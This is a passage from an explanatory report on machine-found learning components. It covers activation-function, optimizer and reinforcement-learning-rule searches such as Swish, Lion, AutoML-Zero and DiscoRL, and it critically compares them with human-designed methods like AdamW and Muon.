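The search used 25 one-input functions, including $x^2$, $\sin x$ and the sigmoid $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It also used ten two-input functions, such as addition, multiplication and the maximum. A single unit therefore allows at most 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 candidates, few enough to try one by one. Feeding units into each other raises the number to around 10¹², and for those larger spaces the team trained a controller with reinforcement learning, as Zoph and Le had done for architectures. The team tested each candidate by substituting it for ReLU in a 20-layer residual network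 and training the network for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10.

The best function was

$$f(x)=x\cdot\sigma(\beta x)$$

where $\beta$ is either a constant or a number that the network learns. With $\beta=1$, an input of 3 gives 2.86, an input of −1 gives −0.27 and an input of −5 gives −0.03. Like ReLU, Swish passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and nearly erases very negative ones, but its curve is smooth and dips below zero in between. At $\beta=0$ it becomes the straight line $x/2$, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches ReLU.

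Swish beat ReLU on all nine kinds of model that Ramachandran and colleagues tested, but the size of the gain varied a lot. On ImageNet, Swish raised the accuracy of the small MobileNet from 72.0% to 74.2%, but that of the much larger Inception-v4 only from 79.2% to 79.3%. Several hand-designed functions also beat ReLU, and two of them beat Swish on Inception-v4. Swish beat GELU, the most similar hand-designed function, with nearly the same shape, in eight of nine comparisons, usually by a few tenths of a point, and tied it in the other. The team tried at least three learning rates for every function on ImageNet, so the comparison there was reasonably fair to the baselines.

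### Who had it first

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel described $x\cdot\sigma(x)$ in 2016, in their paper on GELU, and called it SiLU. Stefan Elfwing, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya proposed the same function for reinforcement learning in February 2017, eight months before the Swish paper. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that Swish with $\beta=1$ is the function Elfwing's group proposed. The survey *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits Elfwing's group with that version but calls Swish the first activation function found by automated search.

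The search's own contribution is therefore to make $\beta$ adjustable in a known function, and this helps very little. On a small NASNet, the median of three runs scored 74.9% with a learned $\beta$ and 74.7% with $\beta$ fixed at 1. On most of the other models, the two versions were about equal. The most common learned values were near 1. Language models later adopted the version with $\beta=1$, as part of a gated layer.

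The rediscovery is still informative because the controller had no access to research papers. It found SiLU by trial and scoring, whereas experts had reached it by reasoning. But the search was easier than the formula suggests, because one of the ten available two-input functions was $\sigma(x_1)\cdot x_2$, which is already a gate. To build Swish, the controller had to make only three choices: that function, $\beta x$ as its first input and $x$ as its second.

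A rediscovery also doesn't show how well the search finds functions that people have not already found. The less familiar functions on its list are better evidence, and their results are discouraging. The team tested its top eight functions in three larger networks. $\cos(x)-x$ beat ReLU on a 164-layer residual network but lost to it by almost two points on a DenseNet with CIFAR-100. Apart from Swish, only $\max(x,\sigma(x))$ matched or beat ReLU on all three networks, and the team set it aside because Swish did better in early experiments.

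### Searching for an optimizer

Optimizers are a harder target because a small change in the update can make training diverge. The standard one is AdamW. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models, describes it as still the reference for most large training runs. For each weight $w$, it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. Leaving out a correction that matters only early in training, its update is

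$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}+\lambda w\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The term $\lambda w$ is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes the step depend on how consistent the gradients are, rather than how large they are. Each running average takes about 4 gigabytes of memory per billion weights at the usual precision.

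Google researchers used reinforcement learning to search for optimizers in 2017 and found two, PowerSign and AddSign, but neither replaced Adam. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched a much wider range of candidates. Each candidate was a program of any length built from 45 mathematical functions. It received the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables, and could use the stored variables in any way. Lion, the optimizer this search found, differs from its predecessors in how it tracks its averages, which the earlier searches could not change.

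Good programs are very rare in such a space. Chen and colleagues sampled more than two million at random, and the best was still much worse than AdamW. So they started from AdamW and applied the evolutionary method of Real and colleagues, inserting, deleting or altering one statement at a time in a population of 1,000. Evolution clearly beat both random search and a search that could change only AdamW's constants, though each baseline had four times as much computation. This is a much better result for the search method than most of the architecture re-tests produced. The choice of method matters more here because, unlike in the DARTS space, almost no candidates work well.

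Each candidate trained a small model for at most 20 minutes on one TPU, Google's AI chip. A single search used 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Only about a tenth needed a training run, because the rest were written differently but computed the same thing as other programs. With restarts, the total was about 3,000 TPU-days.

The target tasks could be more than 10,000 times as large as these tests. When Chen and colleagues checked candidates on a task about 500 times larger, they found that programs could keep improving on the small test while getting worse on the larger one. This began early in half of 50 searches. They therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

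### From the raw program to Lion

Lion is a simplified version of the program that survived the search. That program clipped the gradient, took its arcsine, and calculated a hyperbolic cosine that the next step overwrote. People removed all three steps after checking that the clipping and the arcsine made no difference to quality. They also noticed that three of the statements computed a number's sign in a roundabout way, by dividing the number by the square root of its square.

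The last simplification takes a little algebra. With $g$ for the gradient and $v$ for the stored value, the raw program computed

$$m = 0.899\,v + 0.101\,g, \qquad v_{new} = 1.109\,m - 0.109\,g$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $v_{new}=0.997\,v+0.003\,g$, an ordinary running average, so one stored variable is enough. If the two constants are rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, as the team rounded them, the result is $0.99\,v+0.01\,g$. The finished optimizer, with the stored average renamed $m$, has three lines:

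$$c = 0.9\,m+0.1\,g$$
$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c)+\lambda w\big)$$
$$m \leftarrow 0.99\,m+0.01\,g$$

The first line blends the stored average with the new gradient. The second keeps only the sign of that blend, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount, apart from weight decay. The third updates the stored average, using a smaller share of the new gradient than the first line does. Lion's stored average can therefore cover about ten times as much history as a typical momentum average, while the latest gradient still has a substantial influence on each step.

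In an invented example, a weight of 0.5 has a stored gradient average of 0.10, and the new gradient is −0.30. AdamW also stores an average of squared gradients, which is 0.04 here. Lion needs a smaller learning rate and stronger weight decay than AdamW, so the example uses a learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 1 for Lion, and 0.001 and 0.1 for AdamW.

| Calculation | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
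| Blend history and gradient | 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.06 |
| Rescale | 0.06 / √0.04005 = 0.30 | sign(0.06) = 1 |
| Add weight decay | 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Multiply by learning rate | 0.00035 | 0.00015 |
| New weight | 0.49965 | 0.49985 |
| Values to store | 0.06 and 0.04005 | 0.99 × 0.10 − 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.096 |

If the stored average had been 0.034 instead, the blend would have been 0.0006. AdamW would have barely moved the weight, apart from weight decay, because the stored average and the new gradient nearly cancel out. Lion would have taken the same step as before. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking same-sized steps even in such cases acts as noise and helps the network generalise.

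Optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient go back to at least 1993, and signSGD, a human design from 2018, also has a version with momentum. Lion differs from these by using two different averages. When the team tested this feature on a small vision transformer, a version with a single average reached 78.2% on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for AdamW and 79.5% for Lion, so Lion beat AdamW only with the second average. PowerSign and AddSign both reached 77.4%. But NAdam, a human-designed optimizer, had already mixed the current gradient into the update a second time, for much the same reason. Lion is best described as a recombination of existing ideas with a small but useful change, though the search did assemble it from elementary functions.

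### What Chen and colleagues claimed for Lion

Lion's largest reported gains were on image models. Chen and colleagues reported that it reached the same accuracy as AdamW with as little as a fifth of the compute when they pre-trained vision transformers on JFT, a private Google collection of photographs. It also cut the training steps for an image generator by a factor of 2.3. On two modest text datasets, it trained language models 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Lion stores one average per weight instead of AdamW's two, which let one model train on 8 chips instead of 16. Google used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on search ads.

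Lion's developers reported that it barely helped residual networks and that its advantage shrank with heavy data augmentation or small batches. In the paper's most relevant experiment for large language models, they trained models of up to 7.5 billion parameters on a large, high-quality text collection. They saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, at any point in training. Lion's models scored slightly better on downstream tasks, but the developers regarded perplexity as arguably the more reliable measure.

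### VeLO

In 2022, Luke Metz and colleagues at Google introduced VeLO, an optimizer that is a neural network rather than a short formula. It takes the gradients and other statistics of a training run as input and outputs the changes to the weights. They trained it on thousands of small tasks, which took about 4,000 TPU-months. Lion's search took roughly 100, although the chips may not be comparable.

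The team claimed that VeLO needed no tuning and that, on about half of 83 test tasks, it was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. They acknowledged that VeLO did worse on models above roughly 500 million parameters and on very long runs.

Fady Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO independently in 2023, on a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and disputed the main claims. They found that VeLO does have a critical setting, the planned number of training steps, which the user has to supply and tune for each problem. VeLO did not reliably find better solutions than competing optimizers, and it did not reduce the training loss faster. They questioned whether the results justified using 4,000 TPU-months.

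A learned optimizer is also harder to repair than a discovered formula. Chen's team could read the raw program their search produced and remove the useless parts. Nobody can do that with VeLO's weights, so when VeLO fails on a large model, there is no obvious part to fix.

### Tuned comparisons with AdamW and Muon

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of Lion on language models in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They suspected that many claimed speed-ups came from badly tuned baselines. Changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied training recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. A new optimizer compared with the original recipe could therefore appear up to twice as fast without being any better than well-tuned AdamW.

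Wen's group tuned eleven optimizers separately, one setting at a time, until no change helped. This mattered for Lion, whose best weight decay was about 0.6 while AdamW's was about 0.1. A comparison that gave both the same value would have handicapped one of them. The models had between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The shortest runs used about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient amount for a given compute budget, and the main comparisons went up to eight times that. The group defined speed-up as

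$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{D_{AdamW}}{D_{new}}$$

where $D_{new}$ is the number of tokens on which the new optimizer trained and $D_{AdamW}$ is the number AdamW would need to reach the same final loss. A speed-up of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to do what the other optimizer does with 10 billion.

The leading human-designed rival was Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. AdamW and Lion treat each weight as a separate number. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, keeps a running average $M$ of the gradient matrix, and repeatedly applies

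$$M \leftarrow M\left(aI+bM^{\top}M+c\,(M^{\top}M)^2\right)$$

with suitable constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and five rounds of this formula make the stretches roughly equal. If the gradients push hard in one direction and weakly in another, Muon moves about equally far in both. Lion does something similar to single numbers. For a 1×1 matrix, perfect equalisation would simply return the sign.

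| Optimizer | Designer | Claimed speed-up | Up to about 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Program search | Up to 2× | Up to 5% slower than AdamW, sometimes slightly faster | Not tested |
| Muon | People | 2× | 1.3× to 1.4× | 1.1× |
| Soap | People | 1.4× | About 1.3× | 1.1× |
| Sophia | People | 2× | No significant gain | Not tested |

Lion thus performed about as well as a well-tuned AdamW, and its disadvantage grew with model size. This agrees with Chen's own result on the large text collection. Wen and colleagues tested only language models, so their findings do not apply to the image results, and Lion still saves memory. But on this evidence, the best-known optimizer found by search does not speed up language-model training, while several designed by people do.

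The human-designed optimizers also fell well short of the claims made for them, and none achieved a twofold speed-up. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's gain had fallen to about 10%, no more than that of NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW, and Muon no longer improved scores on downstream tasks. Wen's group extrapolated from its results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, at least in the shortest of the group's training regimes. This prediction is open to doubt, because Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a far larger model, with a variant of Muon.

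Details of the set-up can also change the ranking. In a parallel benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, two other human-designed optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, ranked ahead of Muon. Wen's group thinks this is mainly because Semenov's team used much smaller batches, which favour optimizers that average out noise.

Chen's search probably could not have found Muon. The team wrote that its search space was biased towards methods like AdamW and lacked the functions needed for advanced second-order optimizers, such as Shampoo. Muon belongs to the family of matrix-based methods that grew out of Shampoo and similar designs. Lion's defeat by Muon is therefore stronger evidence of a limited search space than of a weakness in evolutionary search.

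### Optimizer searches in 2025 and 2026

Newer searches have had richer material, but the reported gains remain modest and the tests mostly small. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes an evolved optimizer that combines sign updates like Lion's with terms from Adam, and presents this as convergent evidence that sign updates work. That argument is weak if the search was already given sign updates as an option. The evolved settings also make the optimizer react faster to recent gradients than Adam does, which may simply suit the 500-step runs used to score candidates.

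Language models now write the candidates in some searches. In *CliffSearch*, Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose, combine, repair and review optimizers. As reviewer, the model could reject a candidate as incorrect or unoriginal however well it scored. All candidates trained the same small transformer to predict characters in Shakespeare. The team ran four searches of eight candidates over an initial round and three generations, starting from Adam, AdamW and Muon. Two searches used short, loose prompts, and two used detailed prompts with a stricter review. In each pair, the model wrote both a theory and code for each candidate in one search, and only code in the other.

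| Prompts | Output | Best accepted discovery | Loss | Loss of Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Theory and code | MuonCausalMomentum | 1.778 | 2.442 |
| Loose | Code only | MuonSophiaV3_CosGate | 1.766 | 2.442 |
| Strict | Theory and code | MuonCauchyTrust | 2.873 | 2.442 |
| Strict | Code only | MuonSOAP | 3.763 | 2.442 |

Neither of the strict searches produced an accepted discovery that beat the Adam optimizer it started from. The reviewer turned down some candidates with lower losses because they were too close to published work. One of these reached a loss of 2.558, still worse than Adam's.

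Both successful searches returned modified versions of Muon. Their wins over Adam do not show that the modifications helped, because unmodified Muon might also have beaten Adam. The benchmark is also a poor guide to serious training. Mroueh and colleagues used the same settings for every candidate. They describe signs of overfitting in a companion experiment on the same Shakespeare text, so a candidate may have won by memorising the text more slowly than the others. All the losses here are higher than the validation loss of about 1.47 given for this text in the documentation of nanoGPT, the program they used for training.

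However, the null result is weak evidence of a limit. Each search tested about 32 candidates and spent less than about ten dollars on the language model, whereas Chen's search for Lion tested tens of thousands of programs per run. CliffSearch shows only that a good language model doesn't reliably improve on Adam within a few dozen attempts.

*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested its best optimizer, RS-MR, at a more realistic size, training a model of 1.1 billion parameters on about 3.15 billion tokens. Four language-model agents wrote optimizers in a restricted programming language, and a compiler rejected invalid programs before any training. RS-MR evens out the rows of the momentum matrix, applies Muon's equalising step, and then shrinks the update in blocks of weights where the gradient and its history disagree. The team scored the model in bits per byte, the average number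 of bits it needs to encode one byte of text, where lower is better.

| Optimizer | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.798 |
| Muon | 0.803 |
| AdamW | 0.898 |
| Lion | 0.920 |

RS-MR beat Muon by 0.57% and needed only 0.4% more memory for its stored values. It led at every checkpoint, so the result doesn't depend on when training stopped. But the main text reports neither separate tuning for each optimizer nor repeat runs with new random seeds, and slightly different settings for Muon might close a gap this small. AdamW's score is also a reason for caution, because it trails Muon by almost 12%, whereas Wen's group measured only a slim advantage for Muon at nearly the same model size. AdamW was probably badly tuned here, though the run was also very short for a model this size.

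Li and colleagues call for tests on larger models and longer runs. Even if the gain holds up, RS-MR would count as a recombination, because the matrix step, row normalisation and operations on blocks were all on the list of components that people gave the agents. RS-MR also trains only the matrices inside the transformer, and AdamW trains everything else.

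## Searches that start from elementary operations

The search for Lion began with AdamW, and the search that rediscovered SiLU had a ready-made gate among its operations. A few projects have removed as much of this help as they could, starting from empty programs or randomly initialised learning rules. They have mostly rediscovered known ideas, and it is not obvious how impressive that is.

### AutoML-Zero

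*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms, each comprising a model, its starting weights and its training rule. Each candidate is a program with three functions. *Setup* runs once and prepares a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. *Predict* reads an example and writes a prediction. *Learn* receives the correct label and can change anything in the memory. The evaluator runs Predict and then Learn on each training example, then runs Predict alone on held-out examples and measures the loss.

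A program's instructions come from a list of 65 operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The team restricted the list to operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. The search uses ageing evolution, the method that had produced AmoebaNet, and starts with a population of empty programs. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, replaces a whole function with random instructions, or changes one argument, such as a memory address or a constant.

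Good programs are extremely rare in this space. The team measured their rarity by running random search on an easy task, fitting a linear formula with eight inputs. They allowed only the necessary operations and fixed each function at the length of the known solution. Even so, only about one random program in ten million beat a hand-written linear model trained by gradient descent. For some simple tasks the rate was one in 10¹². Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

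### Backpropagation from a list of instructions

The next task used data from "teacher" networks, each with two layers, ReLU and random weights. Random search found no solution. When evolution had only one teacher to imitate, it wrote that teacher's weights into the program as constants. With as many as 100 teachers, no single set of weights could work, and evolution produced a program that learns them. With readable names and a few lines merged, it is:

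```
Setup:    W = small random matrix
          u = small random vector
          rate = 4.1

Predict:  a = W x
          h = max(0, a)
          prediction = h · u

Learn:    error = label - prediction
          d = rate * error * step(a)
          W = W + outer(d * u, x)
          u = u + d
```

Predict is a two-layer network with ReLU. In Learn, `step(a)` is 1 where `a` is positive and 0 elsewhere, which is the slope of ReLU. The update to `W` multiplies the error by the second layer's weights and by this slope, just as backpropagation does. The update to `u` is slightly wrong because it uses `step(a)` where the correct gradient would use `h`, so it gets the direction right for each weight but not the size.

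In an invented example with one hidden unit, $x$ is 1, $W$ is 0.5, $u$ is 0.4 and the label is 1.2. The prediction is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, $d$ is 0.1, $W$ rises by 0.04 to 0.54 and $u$ rises to 0.5. The new prediction is 0.27. Correct backpropagation would have raised $u$ only to 0.45.

This is the most famous result in the paper, and it came from the more restricted of its two settings. The search could use only operations that appear in two-layer networks, and the functions had a fixed length. The list of operations excluded derivatives, but it did include the step function, which is the one derivative this network needs.

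### Empty programs and small photographs

The main experiment lifted those restrictions. Programs could grow to any length, and Predict and Learn could each choose from 58 operations. Each task, drawn from CIFAR-10 or MNIST (handwritten digits), required the program to tell two classes apart using 8,000 training examples. A random projection had reduced each example to between 8 and 256 numbers. Real and colleagues ran the search on 10,000 processor cores, normally for five days. Each core could check 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, many of them duplicates that needed no new evaluation.

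In the charted run, the search found linear models first, then gradient descent, and later refinements. Evolution beats random search here because each intermediate program gives it something to build on. On pairs of classes that the search had not used, the best program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent in 13 of 20 runs.

The team then tested the best program on full-size images with 3,072 numbers each. They tuned the baselines with as much computation as the search and its tuning had used, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

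| Two-class task | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The evolved program adds random noise to the input $x$ to make one vector, $x+n$, and subtracts the same noise to make another, $x-n$. Its output is

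$$o=(x+n)^{\top}W(x-n)$$

so it multiplies pairs of input values together, which a linear model cannot do. It scales each gradient to length 1 before updating the weights. For its final predictions it uses the sum of all the weight matrices from training, which in a classification task gives the same answers as their average. Noise, multiplicative interactions, normalised gradients and weight averaging were all in the literature, and the team cites earlier work for the last three. The program is a recombination of rediscovered parts.

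Further experiments started from the two-layer network and changed the training conditions. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known remedy for overfitting, while none of 30 control runs with 800 examples did. When training had to be fast, all 30 runs evolved a shrinking learning rate, compared with 3 of 30 when there was more time. These comparisons show that evolution was responding to the problem, whereas a single success might have been luck.

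People still supplied a great deal. They chose the tasks, the split of each program into three functions, and the loop that feeds in labelled examples, so every candidate was a supervised learner before evolution began. They also provided matrix multiplication as a single instruction. Programs processed one example at a time, so they could not use batch normalisation (a standard technique that uses statistics from many examples at once), and they could not express convolutions. Evolved programs sometimes set the learning rate with an expression that happened to give a good value on the search tasks. The team had to find these expressions by hand and replace them with constants before the programs would work on other tasks.

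### Formulas for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and must learn which actions lead to more reward later. Many algorithms learn a value function, an estimate of total future reward. DQN, the DeepMind algorithm that learned to play Atari games in 2013, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. It trains the estimate by temporal-difference learning, which compares it with the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state:

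$$Y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{targ}(s',a'), \qquad L=\big(Q(s,a)-Y\big)^2$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $Q_{targ}$ is an older copy of the network and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes distant rewards count less. If the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the best next value is 6, the target $Y$ is 6.4, so an estimate of 5 would move up toward 6.4. Using one estimate to set the target for another is called bootstrapping.

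Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, evolved the formula for the loss as a graph of up to 20 operations. Starting from random formulas, the search rediscovered the temporal-difference loss when it scored candidates on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. When it scored them only on balancing the pole, it found the same formula without the discount factor.

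This search started with even more built in than AutoML-Zero. Its building blocks included whole neural networks and an operation that picks the largest number from a list. The surrounding program already chose actions by their $Q$ values, stored past experience and kept the older copy of the network. The search only had to connect these parts with a handful of operations.

When Co-Reyes and colleagues started from DQN instead, final performance on the training tasks was 40% higher than from scratch. They highlighted two of the resulting algorithms, after searches that each ran for about 72 hours on 300 processors and tried some 20,000 formulas. DQNClipped uses the ordinary DQN loss in about 95% of updates and pushes the values down in some of the others. DQNReg always pushes them down a little:

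$$L=0.1\,Q(s,a)+\big(Q(s,a)-Y\big)^2$$

DQN tends to overestimate values, and researchers had already published several ways to counter this, including Double DQN in 2015. The team noted that its two formulas also resemble regularisation methods from 2020, and took this as a sign that the search finds structures people were still exploring by hand.

DQNReg is less novel than it looks, though. Completing the square gives

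$$L=\big(Q(s,a)-(Y-0.05)\big)^2+\text{terms without } Q(s,a)$$

The extra terms depend only on $Y$, which stays fixed during an update, so they don't affect learning. DQNReg is therefore exactly DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. A small penalty per step is an old way to make an agent reach a goal sooner, and it also makes untried actions look better by comparison. That fits DQNReg's good results in small grid worlds where the agent has to find a goal.

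DQNReg also beat the baselines on all four Atari games that the team reported, although the search had used no Atari games. In Road Runner it scored 65,516, compared with 44,127 for the best baseline. But the team took the baseline scores from earlier papers, so differences in training and testing may account for some of the gap.

### Learned Policy Gradient

A second line of work learns the update rule as a neural network, as VeLO did for optimizers. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, wanted to know whether a machine could find a substitute for value functions without being given the concept. Their agent outputs a probability for each action and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. The rule, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a recurrent network that reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards and produces two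 things: a number $\hat{\pi}$ for each action taken and a target $\hat{y}$ for each vector. The agent's weights $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat{\pi}-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta D_{KL}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)$$

The first term is the REINFORCE rule that Zoph and Le used, except that the learned number $\hat{\pi}$ replaces the reward minus a running average. The second term moves $y$ towards its target. $D_{KL}$ measures the difference between them, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

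To train the rule, the team let many agents learn with it for several updates, measured their reward, and backpropagated through those updates to find how to change the rule's weights. At first $y$ is useless, and it becomes useful only if the rule learns both to give the agent something worth predicting and to use the predictions.

The rule did both. After training in grid worlds and short chains of decisions, $y$ had high values near rewards, and these spread to neighbouring states, as they would in a value function. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as accurately as from a standard value function. It could also recover values for shorter time horizons, which the single number in a standard value function does not contain. A version of LPG that used a human-designed value function did much worse on the training tasks.

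LPG was trained only in toy environments, yet it exceeded human scores in 14 Atari games. It still performed worse on Atari overall than A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm. The design also made bootstrapping easy to find, because the rule received the predictions for each state and the next state together.

### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, also from Oh's group at Google DeepMind, is a much larger version of the same idea, and it supports the strongest claim so far that a machine-found learning rule beats human-designed ones. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the web page for their *Nature* article, describes a "meta-network" that defines the loss for an agent's policy and for its predictions. Some of these predictions again have no assigned meaning. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the update rule is random at first. Hundreds of agents learn with it in parallel, and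 their performance is used to improve it.

The team discovered the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. In the *Nature* article, it outperformed MuZero, a leading earlier DeepMind system, on Atari. The team also tested it on two sets of environments it had not seen: ProcGen, whose game levels are generated by a program, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. For the second rule, Disco103, they added both sets to the training environments and tested on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beats or is competitive with the state of the art on several challenging benchmarks, and that rules improve with more numerous and varied training environments.

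The Atari record is weaker evidence that Disco57 is a general learning rule than the tests on unseen environments are, because Disco57 was discovered using the same 57 Atari games. Each agent learned to play from scratch, but the rule had already been fitted to those games. The unseen environments had very different observations and available actions, and the rule also trained larger agents than the ones used in discovery.

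Discovery required a lot of computation. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. Disco57 needed about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion altogether. Other laboratories don't have to repeat the search for Disco103, since Google has released its weights and anyone can use it to train new agents.

On this report's scale, DiscoRL is a plausible new component. Oh and colleagues found that its predictions capture upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's future choices will be, which makes them fairly different from a standard value function. But the agents are still neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so the rule works within the existing paradigm. The rule is also hard to check for predecessors because it has no formula to compare with earlier ones.

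### Independent tests

Two researchers have since tested Disco103 on a small scale, and both got mixed results. Gaspard trained small networks for 4 million steps on six well-known tasks, with five agents per method. The agents received the Atari console's memory contents instead of images. Gaspard also learned a new rule from scratch on 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks.

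| Task (mean score) | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, the oldest method in the comparison by more than a decade, beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks. The published results used image-reading networks and 200 million steps per game, so this comparison does not refute them. The other agents may also have lost points because they sampled their actions, while the DQN agents took the action they rated highest. But four of the six tasks are versions of Atari games in Disco103's training set, so a rule that was better in general should have done well on them.

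Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, used even simpler tasks and examined how Disco103 works. The rule has an internal memory that persists between updates. In a game of catching a falling object, agents learned well even when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, the agents failed with multipliers in the smaller half of that range. The rule apparently uses its memory to adjust to the size of the rewards, whereas people usually rescale the rewards instead.

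Disco103 outperformed human-designed algorithms in some comparisons but not others. It scored 0.94 to DQN's 0.77 in a continuous version of the catching game, but 0.73 to DQN's 0.96 in a tracking task. On a test of exploration, Disco103, DQN and A2C all reached the same depth, while PPO, the usual choice for training language models by reinforcement learning, did not get as far.

One of Luo's controls should make readers cautious about the other comparisons. It tested how well Disco103 and DQN recovered when the actions in the catching game suddenly reversed, which made their stored experience misleading. With equal storage capacity, DQN recovered slightly better. Disco103 had seemed to recover much better when the capacities differed, but that advantage came from the set-up and not from a better learning rule.

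### Which rules work on new tasks

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of finding rules for the same parts of reinforcement learning, such as the optimizer and the term in PPO that limits how far each update can go. One method trained a neural network as the rule, another compressed that network into a formula, and a third used the language model o3-mini to write new rules, starting from a human-designed one.

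In two cases, the rules that generalized better were the less original ones. For the PPO term, the language model's rules did worst on the tasks used in the search and best on new tasks. Goldie and colleagues were not surprised, because these rules were very similar to PPO itself. For one of the optimizers, the neural network did well on its training tasks but had overfitted, and the language model's version, which was nearly identical to Adam, did better on other tasks.

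Language models did badly when the rule had many unfamiliar inputs, and the team could not use one for LPG because there was no suitable human algorithm to start from. Turning a network into a formula rarely helped it generalise, although Chen and colleagues had suggested that formulas should generalise better. The comparison is limited because the team ran each search only once and the language model's optimizers had the advantage of a learning rate tuned for each task.

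Newer language-model searches mostly still change one part of a working system. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that holds the agent's network and optimizer fixed and changes only the learning logic. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), evolved versions of SAC, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, beat the project's own SAC baseline by a median of 39.8% over 17 tasks. The score rose from 302 to 647 on a running task, but only from 3,733 to 3,786 on a task with a four-legged robot, an increase far smaller than the variation between runs. The project's SAC baseline is also easier to beat than the best-tuned version available.

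### Two readings of rediscovery

On a generous reading, these searches reached fundamental ideas without access to the literature, so longer searches with more computation should reach ideas that nobody has had. Random search could not find the two-layer network, which supports this reading because it shows that evolution did more than sample from a space full of good answers. LPG is the strongest support, because it arrived at something like a value function from predictions that initially had no meaning, and its version held more information than the textbook value function.

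Sceptics can argue that a search returns whatever its ingredients and tasks already favour. The experiments that changed the tasks fit this view closely. The search produced memorised constants with one teacher and learning with many, and the discount appeared only with a second control task. In both cases the search solved only the problem that people had set. GREMLIN offers slight evidence against the sceptical view, since a rule learned entirely on random games improved on the untrained rule in all six familiar tasks, although it trailed DQN in all of them.

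The backpropagation result is also narrower than its name suggests, because evolution found the update only for one two-layer network. Linnainmaa's method works for a network of any depth, and this generality made it important. Real and colleagues acknowledge that their search would have to discover each further layer separately, and they suggest adding loops or function calls to make deeper structures easier to find. The experiment shows that evolution can assemble about a dozen suitable instructions, but not that it can reinvent the principle behind them.

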